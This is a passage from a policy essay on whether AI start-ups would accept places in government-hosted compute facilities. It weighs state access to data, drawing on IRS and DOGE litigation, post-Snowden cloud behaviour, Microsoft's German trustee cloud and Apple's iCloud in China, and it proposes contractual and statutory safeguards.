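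The government argued that the statute plainly permits the IRS to disclose addresses, and that an officer can be directly engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at the data. The first argument had some success in February 2026, when the D.C. Circuit found that the agreement itself probably complied with the law. But a federal judge in Washington had already ordered the IRS in November 2025 to stop sharing except in strict compliance with the statute, and on 8 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld that order. It found that the procedure the IRS actually used "indisputably contravenes" the law, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. A judge in Massachusetts also prohibited ICE from using the data it had received. At an October hearing on the government's appeal, judges suggested that the government's reading of the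 statute could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

The law did restrain the government, but only after the addresses had left the IRS. By then, staff who resisted had also lost or left their jobs. The acting commissioner left over the agreement, FedScoop reports. Asher-Schapiro (2025) reports in *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* that the agency's chief lawyer refused to hand over more than 7 million addresses because the request did not comply with the law. The government removed the lawyer from the post two days later.

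#### Social security records and DOGE

The other dispute involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending and modernise government computing. Its staff sought records from the Social Security Administration, which holds the addresses and birth dates of most Americans. The government said the staff were working for the agency and needed the data to find fraud and update old systems. A judge in Maryland restricted their access in March 2025, but the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that summer while the case continued.

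In January 2026 the government corrected what it had told the court. *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (Luhby and Sneed, 2026) reports that a DOGE employee had shared Social Security data without the agency's knowledge and against its security rules. For ten days in March 2025, staff had used an outside server that the agency had not approved. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether the data were still on the server, although it stood by its earlier testimony about its safeguards (Michigan Public, *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data*, 2026). *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that one employee had also signed an agreement to share data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results,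 and that two people had received access after the judge had prohibited it.

The government still won the appeal in April 2026, when the Fourth Circuit set aside the restrictions because the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without them. The judges called the new admissions alarming but based their decision on the evidence the lower court had in 2025. Judge Robert King, who partly dissented, wrote that the government had given that court "patently false information". The case continues in Maryland, where the judge refused in June to withdraw or suspend an earlier order that the government opposed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court* reports a similar outcome in a case over education, personnel and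 Treasury records.

#### How far the comparison goes

Officials wanted these records for the president's main domestic policies, and they may never want a small company's model as much. Agencies also hold much business information that has caused no such dispute. But a start-up would have less legal protection than the people in these cases. The tax code has detailed rules that judges could enforce, and it lets victims claim damages. The Privacy Act, on which the social security case partly rests, protects citizens and permanent residents but not companies.

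A start-up would also find it hard to get a court order in time. To block access in advance, it would normally have to show that irreparable harm was likely, which is difficult if it doesn't know who is looking. Challenges to agencies also usually require a "final agency action". The D.C. Circuit treated the IRS's automated procedure as a final action, but not the agreement behind it. An official who copied a single checkpoint might not have taken an action that a court could review in this way.

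### A promise that would be harder to break

A government could close many of these gaps with a statute, a different operator and a better contract. Most of the measures below would make harmful state access less likely, while payments for a breach would reduce a tenant's loss if it happened.

#### A statutory ban on secondary use

Congress could prohibit officials from using a tenant's material for anything except running and securing the facility. This would mainly address other agencies that want the data for their own purposes. The ban should cover use as well as disclosure, apply to contractors, and include the applications and job records that reveal a tenant's research direction. It shouldn't have the kind of general exception for criminal investigations that ICE relied on. Police who suspected a tenant could get a warrant and serve it on the tenant. The statute should also let tenants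 sue, and get a court order, without first proving irreparable harm.

A later Congress could repeal these protections. The statute could therefore provide that any change weakening them applies only to material stored at least 180 days after the change, which would give tenants time to leave. Congress could repeal the delay too, but it would have to do so publicly.

#### An independent operator

An independent operator would help protect the people who control access to the building from political pressure. The IRS's chief lawyer refused an unlawful request and lost the post. A non-profit company with its own board and several years of guaranteed funding could refuse with less personal risk to its managers, provided the government could end its contract only for listed failures. An independent government agency would be less convincing, because President Trump dismissed leaders of several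 such agencies in 2025 despite laws restricting their removal.

#### Logs that the tenant can see

Tenants also need protection against unreported access. The host's systems should log each time someone opens a file, enters a server room or changes the software, and send the tenant a copy of the log. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting or altering an entry would break the chain and make the host's log differ from the tenant's copy. This could work even in a building with a strict cap on outgoing data, because a busy day with 100,000 entries of 200 bytes each would produce 20 megabytes, or 2% of a one-gigabyte daily allowance.

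A log would have made it easier to establish what DOGE's staff shared. But a log can't record what someone does outside the systems it covers, such as attaching a device to a chip, so tenants would also want an outside auditor to inspect the rooms.

#### Outside audit

Auditors can find standing data-sharing arrangements that no tenant would see in its own log. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (June 2026) reported that the IRS had no ready way to list everyone it had agreed to share tax data with. Without such a list, an agency can't reliably enforce its own promises.

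Inspectors general work inside the government, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A tenant should therefore want an auditor that the tenants and host choose together, with the right to visit unannounced and to publish how often officials sought access. Microsoft already publishes similar figures for its customers, and a state host could do the same.

#### Liquidated damages

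Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties agree in advance for a particular breach. The tenant would not have to prove what an unreleased model was worth, which removes one of the main weaknesses of a claim like Monsanto's. The payment could also deter the host. If a copy of the model is worth *V* to the state, and the tenant would detect the copying with probability *q*, then the damages *D* deter the state only if

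*q* × *D* > *V*.

Suppose the copy is worth $50 million to the state and the tenant has a 20% chance of finding out. Damages would have to exceed $250 million to deter the state. But American courts enforce a clause that sets damages in advance only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not a punishment. If the tenant would lose about $100 million, the contract could set damages at roughly that much at most, and the clause would deter the state only if the chance of detection were above 50%. The clause therefore needs good logs and audits to make detection likely enough.

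The government would also have to set money aside. American officials are not allowed to promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so a court might refuse to enforce an open-ended promise to pay. The money should come from the budget of the agency responsible for the breach, because officials may not worry much about a payment from a general Treasury fund.

#### A right to leave with all copies erased

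The right to leave is the best protection against hold-up. In the 30-day example, being able to take a checkpoint on day 15 reduced what the host could demand from $2 million to $560,000. The contract should set a deadline for releasing the tenant's files, drop the clause on data left behind, and exempt the files from the cap on outgoing data. The right to leave also protects a tenant from a new government with different priorities, if the tenant gets enough notice to go.

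Any old checkpoints left on the system would remain within reach of every later administration. The host should therefore delete the tenant's files, backups and job records and let the auditor confirm the deletion. The host may not be able to erase everything, as with Oak Ridge's tape archive, but a tenant that kept its own encryption key can destroy the key, which makes any forgotten copies unreadable.

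None of these measures would fully protect against a covert copy taken from a running machine, and a contract would not deter an intelligence agency willing to break the law in secret. Against such an agency, the measures could at most increase the number of people who would have to cooperate and the chance that one of them would object. A department could offer its first tenants the logs, the audit and most of the exit terms by contract, without waiting for Congress to pass the ban.

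## Have companies avoided hosts because they feared state access?

Logs, audits and exit rights cost a government money and limit what it can do, so it would want to know how many tenants it would lose without them. The best evidence is how companies have behaved when they believed a state could read their files. Most of it concerns email, documents and business software that foreign customers keep with American cloud companies.

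Only departures that would not have happened without fear of government access support the claim that this fear keeps tenants away. A German manager may tell a pollster that American surveillance is worrying and that the firm will probably leave its American provider, then renew the contract. A firm that does leave may have found a better price, obeyed a regulator or feared that Washington would cut off the service. Fear of a cut-off is a separate concern because it calls for a spare supplier, rather than the encryption or different host needed to guard against government access.

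### What AI developers have done with their weights

The five Polish start-ups that Interface interviewed did not yet have a public facility that they could have turned down. Larger developers have even given finished models to the state. Anthropic let its models run on Pentagon systems that it could not see into. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory.

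So two of the companies with the most valuable model weights in the world agreed to put them on government machines. But both were supplying a customer and were presumably well rewarded in money or goodwill. They also handed over only a finished product and kept their code, failed experiments and plans in-house, which a start-up training in a state facility could not do.

### After the Snowden disclosures

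In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Some described PRISM, a programme that collects foreigners' communications from American internet companies under section 702. Foreign customers, who might have thought of such access as only a legal possibility, suddenly learned that it was routine. The aftermath is therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether fear of state access makes companies avoid hosts.

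Within weeks of Edward Snowden's leaks, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked its members how they had reacted. About 500 answered, according to Nextgov's *US Firms Worry Edward Snowden Is Wrecking Their Business* (2013). Of those outside the United States, 56% said they were less likely to use an American cloud provider, and 10% had cancelled a project with one.

Castro (2013) turned these answers into a forecast, *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Castro expected American companies' share of the foreign cloud market to fall from 85% in 2014 to 75% in 2016 even without the leak, as competitors grew. With the leak, the 2016 share would be 65% in the low-loss forecast and 55% in the high-loss one. The foreign market would be worth $113.9 billion that year, so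 every ten points of lost share came to about $11.4 billion. With the smaller losses for 2014 and 2015, the total was $21.5 billion to $35 billion.

A tenth of the survey's respondents had cancelled a project, and from this Castro estimated that American companies would lose at least a tenth of the market. This inference is weak because a firm that cancels one project may keep twenty others with the same provider.

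Later forecasts varied widely. *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, by the research firm Forrester, argued that the loss could reach $180 billion if customers cared more about spying than about the benefits of the cloud. Forrester later concluded that they didn't. Its *PRISM's Business Impact* reported that fewer than a third of companies outside the United States had moved data away from American partners, and put the loss over three years at about $47 billion. That is more than Castro's high figure, but the two aren't comparable because Forrester's includes outsourcing as well as cloud services. ITIF raised its own forecast in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015), predicting that the damage would far exceed $35 billion because the whole American technology sector had suffered.

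"Fewer than a third" could still be many companies. Capacity Media reported a similar result from a survey of 1,000 by NTT, a Japanese telecommunications group that sells cloud services, in which 31% reported moving data. But a company that had moved only one database could truthfully report this, and sales figures suggest that few moved everything. In the second quarter of 2014, revenue from Microsoft's commercial cloud service was 147% higher than a year earlier. Amazon's figures were weaker, with foreign revenue in the part of its accounts that included its cloud growing by only about 2%, but Amazon had just cut some cloud prices by 28% to 51%.

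Microsoft's cloud business was young and had many American customers, so fear abroad may have slowed its growth without anyone noticing. Over a longer period, though, European customers moved towards American providers. According to the European Commission, EU providers lost almost half their share of the European market between 2017 and 2022, when Snowden's disclosures were already well known.

Some companies did lose business quickly. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* reports that ServInt, a web host, lost more than half of its overseas clients, that the German government decided to end a contract with the telecommunications company Verizon, and that the equipment maker Cisco expected its revenue to fall about 10% in a quarter. Castro noted that Artmotion, a Swiss host, told reporters its revenue rose 45% in a month. Websites are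 fairly easy to move, which may explain why ServInt suffered so much more than Microsoft. Cisco and others also reported falling sales in China. ITIF complained that foreign governments were using anger over surveillance as a pretext to protect their own industries, so some of these customers may have been following official policy.

Most companies stayed with their hosts and used more encryption. Over 90% of those Forrester surveyed said the leak had led to greater use of encryption. This approach suits stored documents better than training runs. A tenant training a model in a state facility would also have to rely on confidential computing.

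#### Two statistical studies

Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015), in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, examined how investors reacted. They collected 27 disclosures from June 2013 to March 2014 that linked a listed company to NSA surveillance. For each one they calculated the company's abnormal return, the part of the day's change in its share price that the wider market does not explain:

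abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ).

Here *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's return, while *α* and *β* describe how the share had moved with the market over 150 earlier trading days. If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.2%. If it rises by only 0.9%, its abnormal return is −0.3%.

The average abnormal return on the day of a disclosure was −0.27%. Chance would produce a fall of that size about one time in six even if the news had no effect, so this figure gives only weak support to the paper's conclusion that the disclosures damaged investors' confidence. A third of the cases also involved malware and other technical attacks, where the company might have been a victim rather than a helper. Because the returns reflect the views of investors rather than customers, they suggest at most that shareholders did not expect customers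 to leave in large numbers.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) compared the volume of Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. In the United States, searches for terms that might get a person into trouble with the government fell by around 5%, as Tucker explained in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Abroad, people also searched less for personally sensitive subjects such as eating disorders.

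This is stronger evidence than the surveys provide that fear of a state changes behaviour, because the researchers observed what people did. But it concerns individuals, and Tucker pointed out that the data could not show whether foreign users had switched to a search engine outside the United States. A company that changes its host has to move its files and retrain its staff, which takes far more effort than not typing a word.

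### A cloud that Microsoft could not open alone

Microsoft soon let German customers pay for protection from American access. In November 2015 it announced a separate cloud in two German data centres. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, would act as "data trustee" and control all access to customers' files. Customers signed an extra agreement with T-Systems. Deutsche Telekom earned about €1 billion a year from cloud services and hoped to more than double that by the end of 2018.

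A Microsoft engineer who needed to repair a customer's failed mail server had no standing access to the system, and Microsoft had no way to grant it. Microsoft explained that the engineer had to give T-Systems a reason connected with running the service. T-Systems could then open one part of the system for a limited time, and its staff watched the engineer work. The system automatically withdrew permission when the time ran out and recorded the engineer's access in a log that Microsoft could not reach. T-Systems also escorted anyone from Microsoft who entered the building.

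Microsoft might still have gained access by issuing itself a certificate, the digital identity document that computers use to set up encrypted connections. An outside body therefore had to approve every new certificate. Traffic between the two data centres used a leased German line, and customers' data was not backed up abroad.

The arrangement was meant to let Microsoft tell an American judge that it did not control the files. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2015) warned that no American or European court had tested the model, and a judge applying the looser American test of control might have asked what Microsoft could do in practice. Microsoft still wrote the software, and Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* notes that a government might have made the company add a back door.

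Some customers chose Microsoft's German cloud because of rules they had to follow. The chief digital officer of the Hamburg Port Authority, quoted by Microsoft, said that the service met the port's compliance restrictions. But there were too few such customers. In August 2018, less than two years after the first services opened, Microsoft stopped accepting new customers and adding features. It closed the cloud on 29 October 2021, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*.

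Microsoft said that customers' needs had changed and that the cloud's isolation from its global network limited the flexibility they wanted. Nextcloud, citing the business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, says the service cost 25% more than an ordinary cloud, its servers often crashed, and companies had delays connecting to their Asian subsidiaries. Microsoft reportedly lost over €100 million. Nextcloud sells a competing product and was keen to advertise the failure. But a practitioner's blog, *Azure Germany Learning* (2019), also complains that the German cloud never had comparable features and that T-Systems had trouble selling it.

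The price puts a rough limit on how much customers feared American access. Suppose a firm would pay €100,000 a year for the ordinary cloud or €125,000 for the German one, and would lose €5 million if American officials read its files. The extra €25,000 is worth paying only if the trustee lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least half a percentage point. A cautious firm might have believed in 2013 that it would. Once they also considered the missing features and crashes, most firms seem to have decided that the protection was not worth it.

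The product's flaws make its failure weaker evidence about customers' fear. Nobody offered German companies a full-featured, reliable cloud with a trustee at 25% extra, so nobody learned how many would have bought it. Deutsche Telekom's own T Cloud Public may provide a fairer test. Langkamp, in *Hyperscaler Power with European Sovereignty*, reports that it already has 80% of the core functions of the leading providers and should have all of them by the end of 2026, though these are the seller's figures. For customers who prefer to stay with Microsoft, Directions on Microsoft (2026) says the old trade-off continues, because every protection costs extra, many limit what the customer can do, and none is complete.

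A trustee also changed which state a customer had to trust. A customer that feared US government access was giving its keys to a company partly owned by the German government, which is Deutsche Telekom's largest shareholder. Castro had pointed out in 2013 that German intelligence could monitor telecommunications without a court order.

### Who has left American suppliers since 2020

European governments now talk about leaving American technology far more than they did after Snowden, and a few have started to do it. Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, lists 22 decisions by public bodies to move away from market-leading software, with the reasons they gave. Sorting the list by period shows how the reasons changed:

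| Period | Decisions | Cited cost | Cited lock-in to a supplier | Cited digital sovereignty | Cited control over data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2012 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013–2018 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020–2025 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Only one of the eight decisions between 2013 and 2018 mentioned sovereignty, even though the Snowden disclosures were recent. That changed in the 2020s, when decisions began to refer to geopolitical risk, uncertainty about the American administration and investment in local industry. "Digital sovereignty" can include a fear of foreign officials reading files, but only the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, in 2024, listed control over data as a separate reason. Sarkar collected prominent cases rather than a representative sample, so the list can't show how many public bodies considered moving and stayed. Some entries are only announcements.

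Recent migrations have more to do with cut-offs. In a set of campaign slides, GI (2026), the German society of computer scientists, names Schleswig-Holstein, which is moving 30,000 workplaces, along with the International Criminal Court, the German armed forces and the Robert Koch Institute, a public-health agency. The slides promise three proofs that data are not safe in any American data centre. Yet all three are cases in which Microsoft stopped providing a service:

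- Amsterdam Trade Bank lost access to its own data and became insolvent. It belonged to a Russian banking group under sanctions, so it had other troubles too.
- After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, its chief prosecutor and judges lost their email, according to GI. Microsoft denies that it ever suspended its services to the court as a whole.
- Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner with 6,500 petrol stations, came to a standstill for a week. The sanctions in that case came from the European Union.

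None of these customers suffered because an official read its files, and moving to a European provider would not have helped Nayara. Microsoft's response also suggests that cut-offs are what its European customers ask about. The commentary *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin and Edelman, 2026) reports that the company promised to fight any order to suspend its European services, wrote this promise into contracts with governments, and stored backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The backup copies don't stop an American court from demanding a customer's data, a risk that Microsoft's own lawyer, speaking before the French Senate, could not rule out.

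Both authors work for Edelman, a public-relations firm, and they also cite its 2026 survey of public trust. In Germany, 63% of respondents trusted companies headquartered there, and 34% trusted foreign ones. The survey measured the public's trust in companies in general, so it is weak evidence of what a chief technology officer will buy. It also doesn't separate American companies from other foreign ones.

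Other public bodies are still moving towards Microsoft. At least six German states planned to adopt its Teams or Microsoft 365 software despite warnings from computer scientists, according to *Microsoft cloud data trap?*, published by the German university RPTU. Even the European Commission has not excluded American technology from its own sovereign cloud. In April 2026 it awarded four contracts worth up to €180 million in total, and one of the winning groups uses Google's technology, run by the French company S3NS. The other three rely on European technology and received a higher sovereignty rating.

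Businesses leave fewer public records. Deutsche Telekom reports, in a paper promoting its services, that Volkswagen has hired T-Systems to build and run a private cloud for the whole group. New applications already run there, and older ones are to follow. A car maker might do this for control, cost or secrecy, and the supplier's paper does not establish which. Sarkar also analysed more than 700 comments on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, and found people willing to accept worse software to use a European supplier. People who join a discussion about leaving American technology are presumably keener to leave than most.

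Market figures show no large-scale move away from the American companies that dominate the European cloud market. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, attributes about 53% of their investment value to foreign operators and only 11% to domestic ones, with the rest unassigned. American companies alone operate about half. Many of these data centres exist because a government wanted computing power on its own soil, and that government then let a foreign company run them.

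Once a customer depends on a provider, leaving is hard. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes observers who say European governments and companies rarely manage to switch even from one American supplier to another. So the small number of departures does not prove the customers who stayed are content.

*Heads in the Clouds* (2021), which tracked where universities' email ran, provides evidence on customers who never moved to cloud providers. In 2020 five companies handled email for 78% of the leading research universities in the United States, while in June 2021 the share using cloud providers was about 8% in France and 2% in Germany. German universities have long run their own computing centres, and habit or privacy law may explain their low share as much as fear does. Still, their example shows that institutions with a working alternative can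 avoid cloud providers for years. In the Netherlands, universities moved towards Microsoft between late 2018 and early 2020. The paper assumes they were worried about Google and European privacy law, in which case they responded by switching from one American company to another.

### Apple's Chinese customers

Apple accepted a state-owned host because it wanted to stay in the Chinese market. China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, and Chinese licensing rules required Apple to have a local partner to offer iCloud there, its storage service for photos, messages and backups. On 28 February 2018, Apple transferred the accounts of users in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. It also moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China.

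Apple said it had argued against the rules and lost, and that withdrawing iCloud would have left its users with a worse service and less privacy. It also said it kept control of the keys, had built no back doors, and would answer only valid legal requests about particular users.

In May 2021, *The New York Times* reported, based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, that workers of the state-owned partner ran the computers. It also reported that Apple had given up the key-protection hardware it used elsewhere because China would not approve it. Apple stored the keys in the same data centres as the files. Experts who reviewed the arrangement said Apple could hardly stop the Chinese government from getting the data. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users or their data, in China or anywhere else.

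The legal structure mattered as much as the hardware. American law generally bars American providers from giving Chinese police the contents of customers' accounts. Under the new terms, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data became the legal owner of the Chinese customers' data, so the authorities could ask it instead of Apple. The newspaper also reported, from Apple's published figures, that in the three years before the law took effect, Apple challenged 42 Chinese requests for the contents of iCloud accounts and handed over none. In the three years after, Apple provided contents in nine cases and challenged three. The totals are small and don't cover anything Guizhou-Cloud may have provided itself, but they fit the view that a host's willingness to resist protects its users.

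Apple earned about a fifth of its revenue in the China region and had most of its products assembled there, so refusing would have been extremely expensive. It had no acceptable alternative, in the first section's sense, so its decision to stay is weak evidence of whether it trusted the host. Its customers also bore most of the risk, because Apple put their photos and messages on those machines, not the iPhone's source code. An AI developer that trained its models in a state-hosted facility would be risking its own most valuable property, and might be much more careful.

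### From office files to model weights

In each case, far more companies worried about state access than moved. If start-ups behaved like office customers, a state host could expect many complaints about access in its consultation, but fewer empty places than those complaints suggested.

This forecast is too optimistic for the host, for three reasons. Unlike office-software customers, the host's tenants would have no private company between them and the state. The theft of a few emails rarely destroys a business, but the theft of a start-up's model weights could, because they might be most of what it has. And a developer can choose a new host before each training run, because moving a 140-gigabyte model to another data centre is much easier than moving 30,000 civil servants to new software.

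The closest precedent may therefore be a company with secrets that states really want. Castro cites a report from December 2011, before the Snowden disclosures, that a defence company had dropped Microsoft's cloud over the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law. The company was Britain's BAE Systems, whose lawyers had blocked a plan to adopt Office 365. BAE's stated reason for rejecting the host was state access. This is a single case, and defence companies must also follow their governments' secrecy rules, but a developer of powerful models resembles BAE more than it resembles a local government.

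Other differences suggest that office data overstate the problem. Public bodies have legal duties to protect citizens' records, and voters and newspapers press them to buy European. A start-up answers mainly to its investors, who may care more about the price of computing. A university can run its own mail server in the basement, but a thousand accelerators would not fit there. Model weights also lose their value quickly. If algorithms improved at the same rate as between 2012 and 2023, a competitor could match a model's performance 16 months later with a quarter of the computing power. A firm that expects to replace its model within a year may accept a risk that would be unacceptable to a hospital, which must protect patients' records for decades. This reasoning applies less to the firm's research plans, which are worth most before anyone else has seen the results.

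A host could measure the fear directly by renting out identical machines under two contracts. Under the cheaper one, the host would keep its usual right to inspect files. The other would cost perhaps 10% more, let tenants hold their own encryption keys and limit inspection to cases of specific suspicion. Unlike the buyers of Microsoft's German cloud, tenants would get the same machines and features under either contract, so the share who paid extra would show how much they valued protection from the host.

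## Would a start-up accept a place that a foreign-owned firm refuses?

Until a host runs such an experiment, the best anyone can do is set out what a firm would weigh and see which items change its answer. The inequality in the first section covered price, theft and state access. A real firm would also count the cost of following the host's rules, and any customers or investors it might lose by moving in. It gains by accepting a place if

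*S* + (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *T* > *q* × *A* + *C* + *D*.

On the left, *S* is what the firm saves on computing, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances that somebody other than the host state steals its work at its best alternative and at the state host, respectively, and *T* is its loss from a theft. On the right, *q* is the added exposure to harmful state access, *A* is the loss from such access, *C* is the cost of compliance, and *D* is the business and investment the firm would lose.

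### Two invented firms

The figures below are invented. They describe a domestic start-up and a larger foreign-owned firm that receive the same offer.

| $ million, except percentages | Start-up | Foreign-owned firm |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on computing, *S* | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of outside theft, *p*₀ and *p*₁ | 10% and 3% | 10% and 3% |
| Loss from theft, *T* | 100 | 300 |
| **Total benefit** | **27** | **26** |
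| Added exposure, *q* | 2% | 8% |
| Loss from state access, *A* | 100 | 300 |
| Compliance, *C* | 5 | 8 |
| Lost customers and investors, *D* | 3 | 10 |
| **Total cost** | **10** | **42** |
| Decision | Accepts | Refuses |

The start-up gains $20 million in cheaper computing and $7 million in protection against theft, at a cost of $10 million. It would accept the place unless it thought hosting raised the risk of state access by more than 19 percentage points. The foreign-owned firm would accept only if it thought the increase was below about 2.7 points.

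On these figures, fear of the state leads the foreign-owned firm to refuse but hardly affects the start-up. Replacing the firm's figures with the start-up's, one group at a time, shows this. With the start-up's $20 million saving, the firm would still be $1 million short of accepting. With the start-up's lower compliance and customer costs, it would be $6 million short. With the start-up's added exposure of 2%, the firm's costs would fall to $24 million and it would accept.

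### What a start-up can get elsewhere

Start-ups are short of capital, so cheap computing matters a lot to them. *Offer Beyond Investment*, Sovereign AI's page for companies seeking help from a £500 million British government fund, calls computing power "often a defining constraint" for founders. In April 2026 the fund gave six start-ups up to a million free GPU-hours each on state supercomputers, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received more than 200 applications, for over 67 million GPU-hours in total, within three months of its launch.

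Isambard-AI, one of the machines on offer, has 5,400 accelerators, so it could supply about 47 million GPU-hours in a year of continuous use. The applicants wanted the equivalent of roughly 17 months on the entire machine.

These start-ups applied even though a million GPU-hours is worth only about $3 million at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. If the invented start-up saved $3 million instead of $20 million, its benefits and costs would both be $10 million, so it would have no reason to prefer either choice. The British machines also lack SL5 protection, so applicants could not count on much of the $7 million benefit from lower theft. Presumably they put the combined cost of state access, compliance and lost business well below $3 million. This is fairly good evidence that many start-ups aren't very afraid of a state host. But applying doesn't commit a start-up to using the machines, and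 the count leaves out founders who didn't apply because they feared the state.

The saving can also be large relative to a firm's budget. The University of Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, and its *UK Sovereign AI* says that Doubleword, one of the six start-ups, runs finished models there at 90–95% lower cost than other leading providers. Doubleword's business is making models cheaper to run, so the figure may reflect its own software as much as state support.

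Private alternatives are improving, though. Cloud companies commonly give young firms free credits, usually worth a few hundred thousand dollars at most. At $3 an hour per accelerator, $300,000 pays for 1,000 accelerators for about four days, which is enough for experiments but not for a month-long run. In July 2026 NVIDIA began supplying chips to cloud companies without full payment upfront, in exchange for a share of the rental income. The scheme is meant for young AI companies that struggle to finance computing, often even when they have long-term customers (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*).

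A few founders have the reputation to get computing from an investor. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that four senior Google researchers left to found the start-up Discovery Loop. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in it and is supplying computing for at least the first year.

A developer may also have to give a private partner some of its secrets. The FTC, an American competition regulator, studied the deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google backed OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies provided discounted computing in return for shares in the developers or their profits, and the developers committed to spend billions of dollars on cloud services. The cloud companies also got access to model specifications and development methods, and at least one of them saw its partnership as a "bridge" to building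 leading models itself. The FTC added that such deals can make it harder for a developer to change provider.

A government that copied a start-up's methods would probably not launch a competing chatbot, whereas these cloud companies were developing their own AI models. A start-up offered a similar deal should therefore count the partner's access as a drawback of the private option, which makes the state host look better. A start-up that only rents machines at the ordinary price gives away much less.

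### What investors and founders might fear

In return for free computing, the British fund got a right of first refusal on future investments in several of the start-ups. Outside investors may hesitate to spend weeks valuing a company if the state can then take the deal. But a government that wants to invest makes a young company look more likely to survive.

In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, partly in exchange for grants it had already promised. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) raised the same prospect for AI developers. An investor might reasonably fear that accepting cheap computing now could lead to a request for shares later. Encryption does not address that fear, which is about control of the company.

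Government involvement can also bring in customers. In August 2026 the White House and leading developers agreed on a voluntary system that lets officials review a closed model for up to 30 days before its release. According to Nolan, smaller and open-source laboratories worried mainly about being left out, because customers might prefer models that looked "government-approved". If a place in a secure state facility carried similar prestige, *D* would be negative for some start-ups and so count as a benefit.

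Founders have a further reason for caution because a start-up may depend on a single secret. In the inequality, a 2% chance of losing $100 million counts as a loss of $2 million. A founder whose savings and career are tied up in the company would probably feel it as a larger loss. But theft by somebody else would be just as ruinous. If the founder counts both losses at three times their money value, the protection against theft is worth $21 million and the added risk of state access counts as a $6 million loss. So a fear of losing everything can favour moving in, as long as the state host reduces the risk of theft by more than it increases the risk of state access.

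Venture investors can worry less about espionage because they spread their money over dozens of companies, most of which will fail for other reasons. If a founder and an investor disagreed about using a state host, the founder would probably be more afraid.

### Paperwork and waiting

Compliance could burden a start-up more than state access, as it does in the invented example. OLCF's *Industry PI Agreement* (2024) requires industrial users at Oak Ridge to file quarterly reports on their progress and problems and to prepare summary slides. People who work with sensitive data must also sign the security rules each year. These rules forbid them to test the facility's security mechanisms, so a tenant can't check for itself whether the host's protections work. OLCF also warns that it doesn't back up the storage it sets aside for sensitive projects, so the tenant must arrange its own copies.

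A start-up can fill in the forms in days but may wait months for a place. INCITE (2024), a Department of Energy programme that allocates up to 60% of the time on the large machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge, holds one competition a year. Applications close in late June, winners hear at the end of October, and work starts in January. Only a quarter to a third of new proposals succeed. If algorithms improved as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a competitor could match the winner's planned model with about 40% less computing by the time the winner began. A secure facility for start-ups would need a much faster process or a very low price.

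### Whether a foreign-owned firm may move in

A foreign-owned firm's exposure increases more, mainly because hosting puts its weights within reach of a government that may have had little power over them before. It is also likely to save less, since governments tend to reserve subsidies for companies that benefit the domestic economy. A large firm can often negotiate cheap computing elsewhere. The FTC noted that Google publicly offered discounts of around 56% on some accelerators for three-year commitments. If the normal price were $4 an hour, the customer would pay about $1.76, well below the $3 assumed for the state host. A start-up with six months of cash couldn't get that discount because it can't promise three years of payments.

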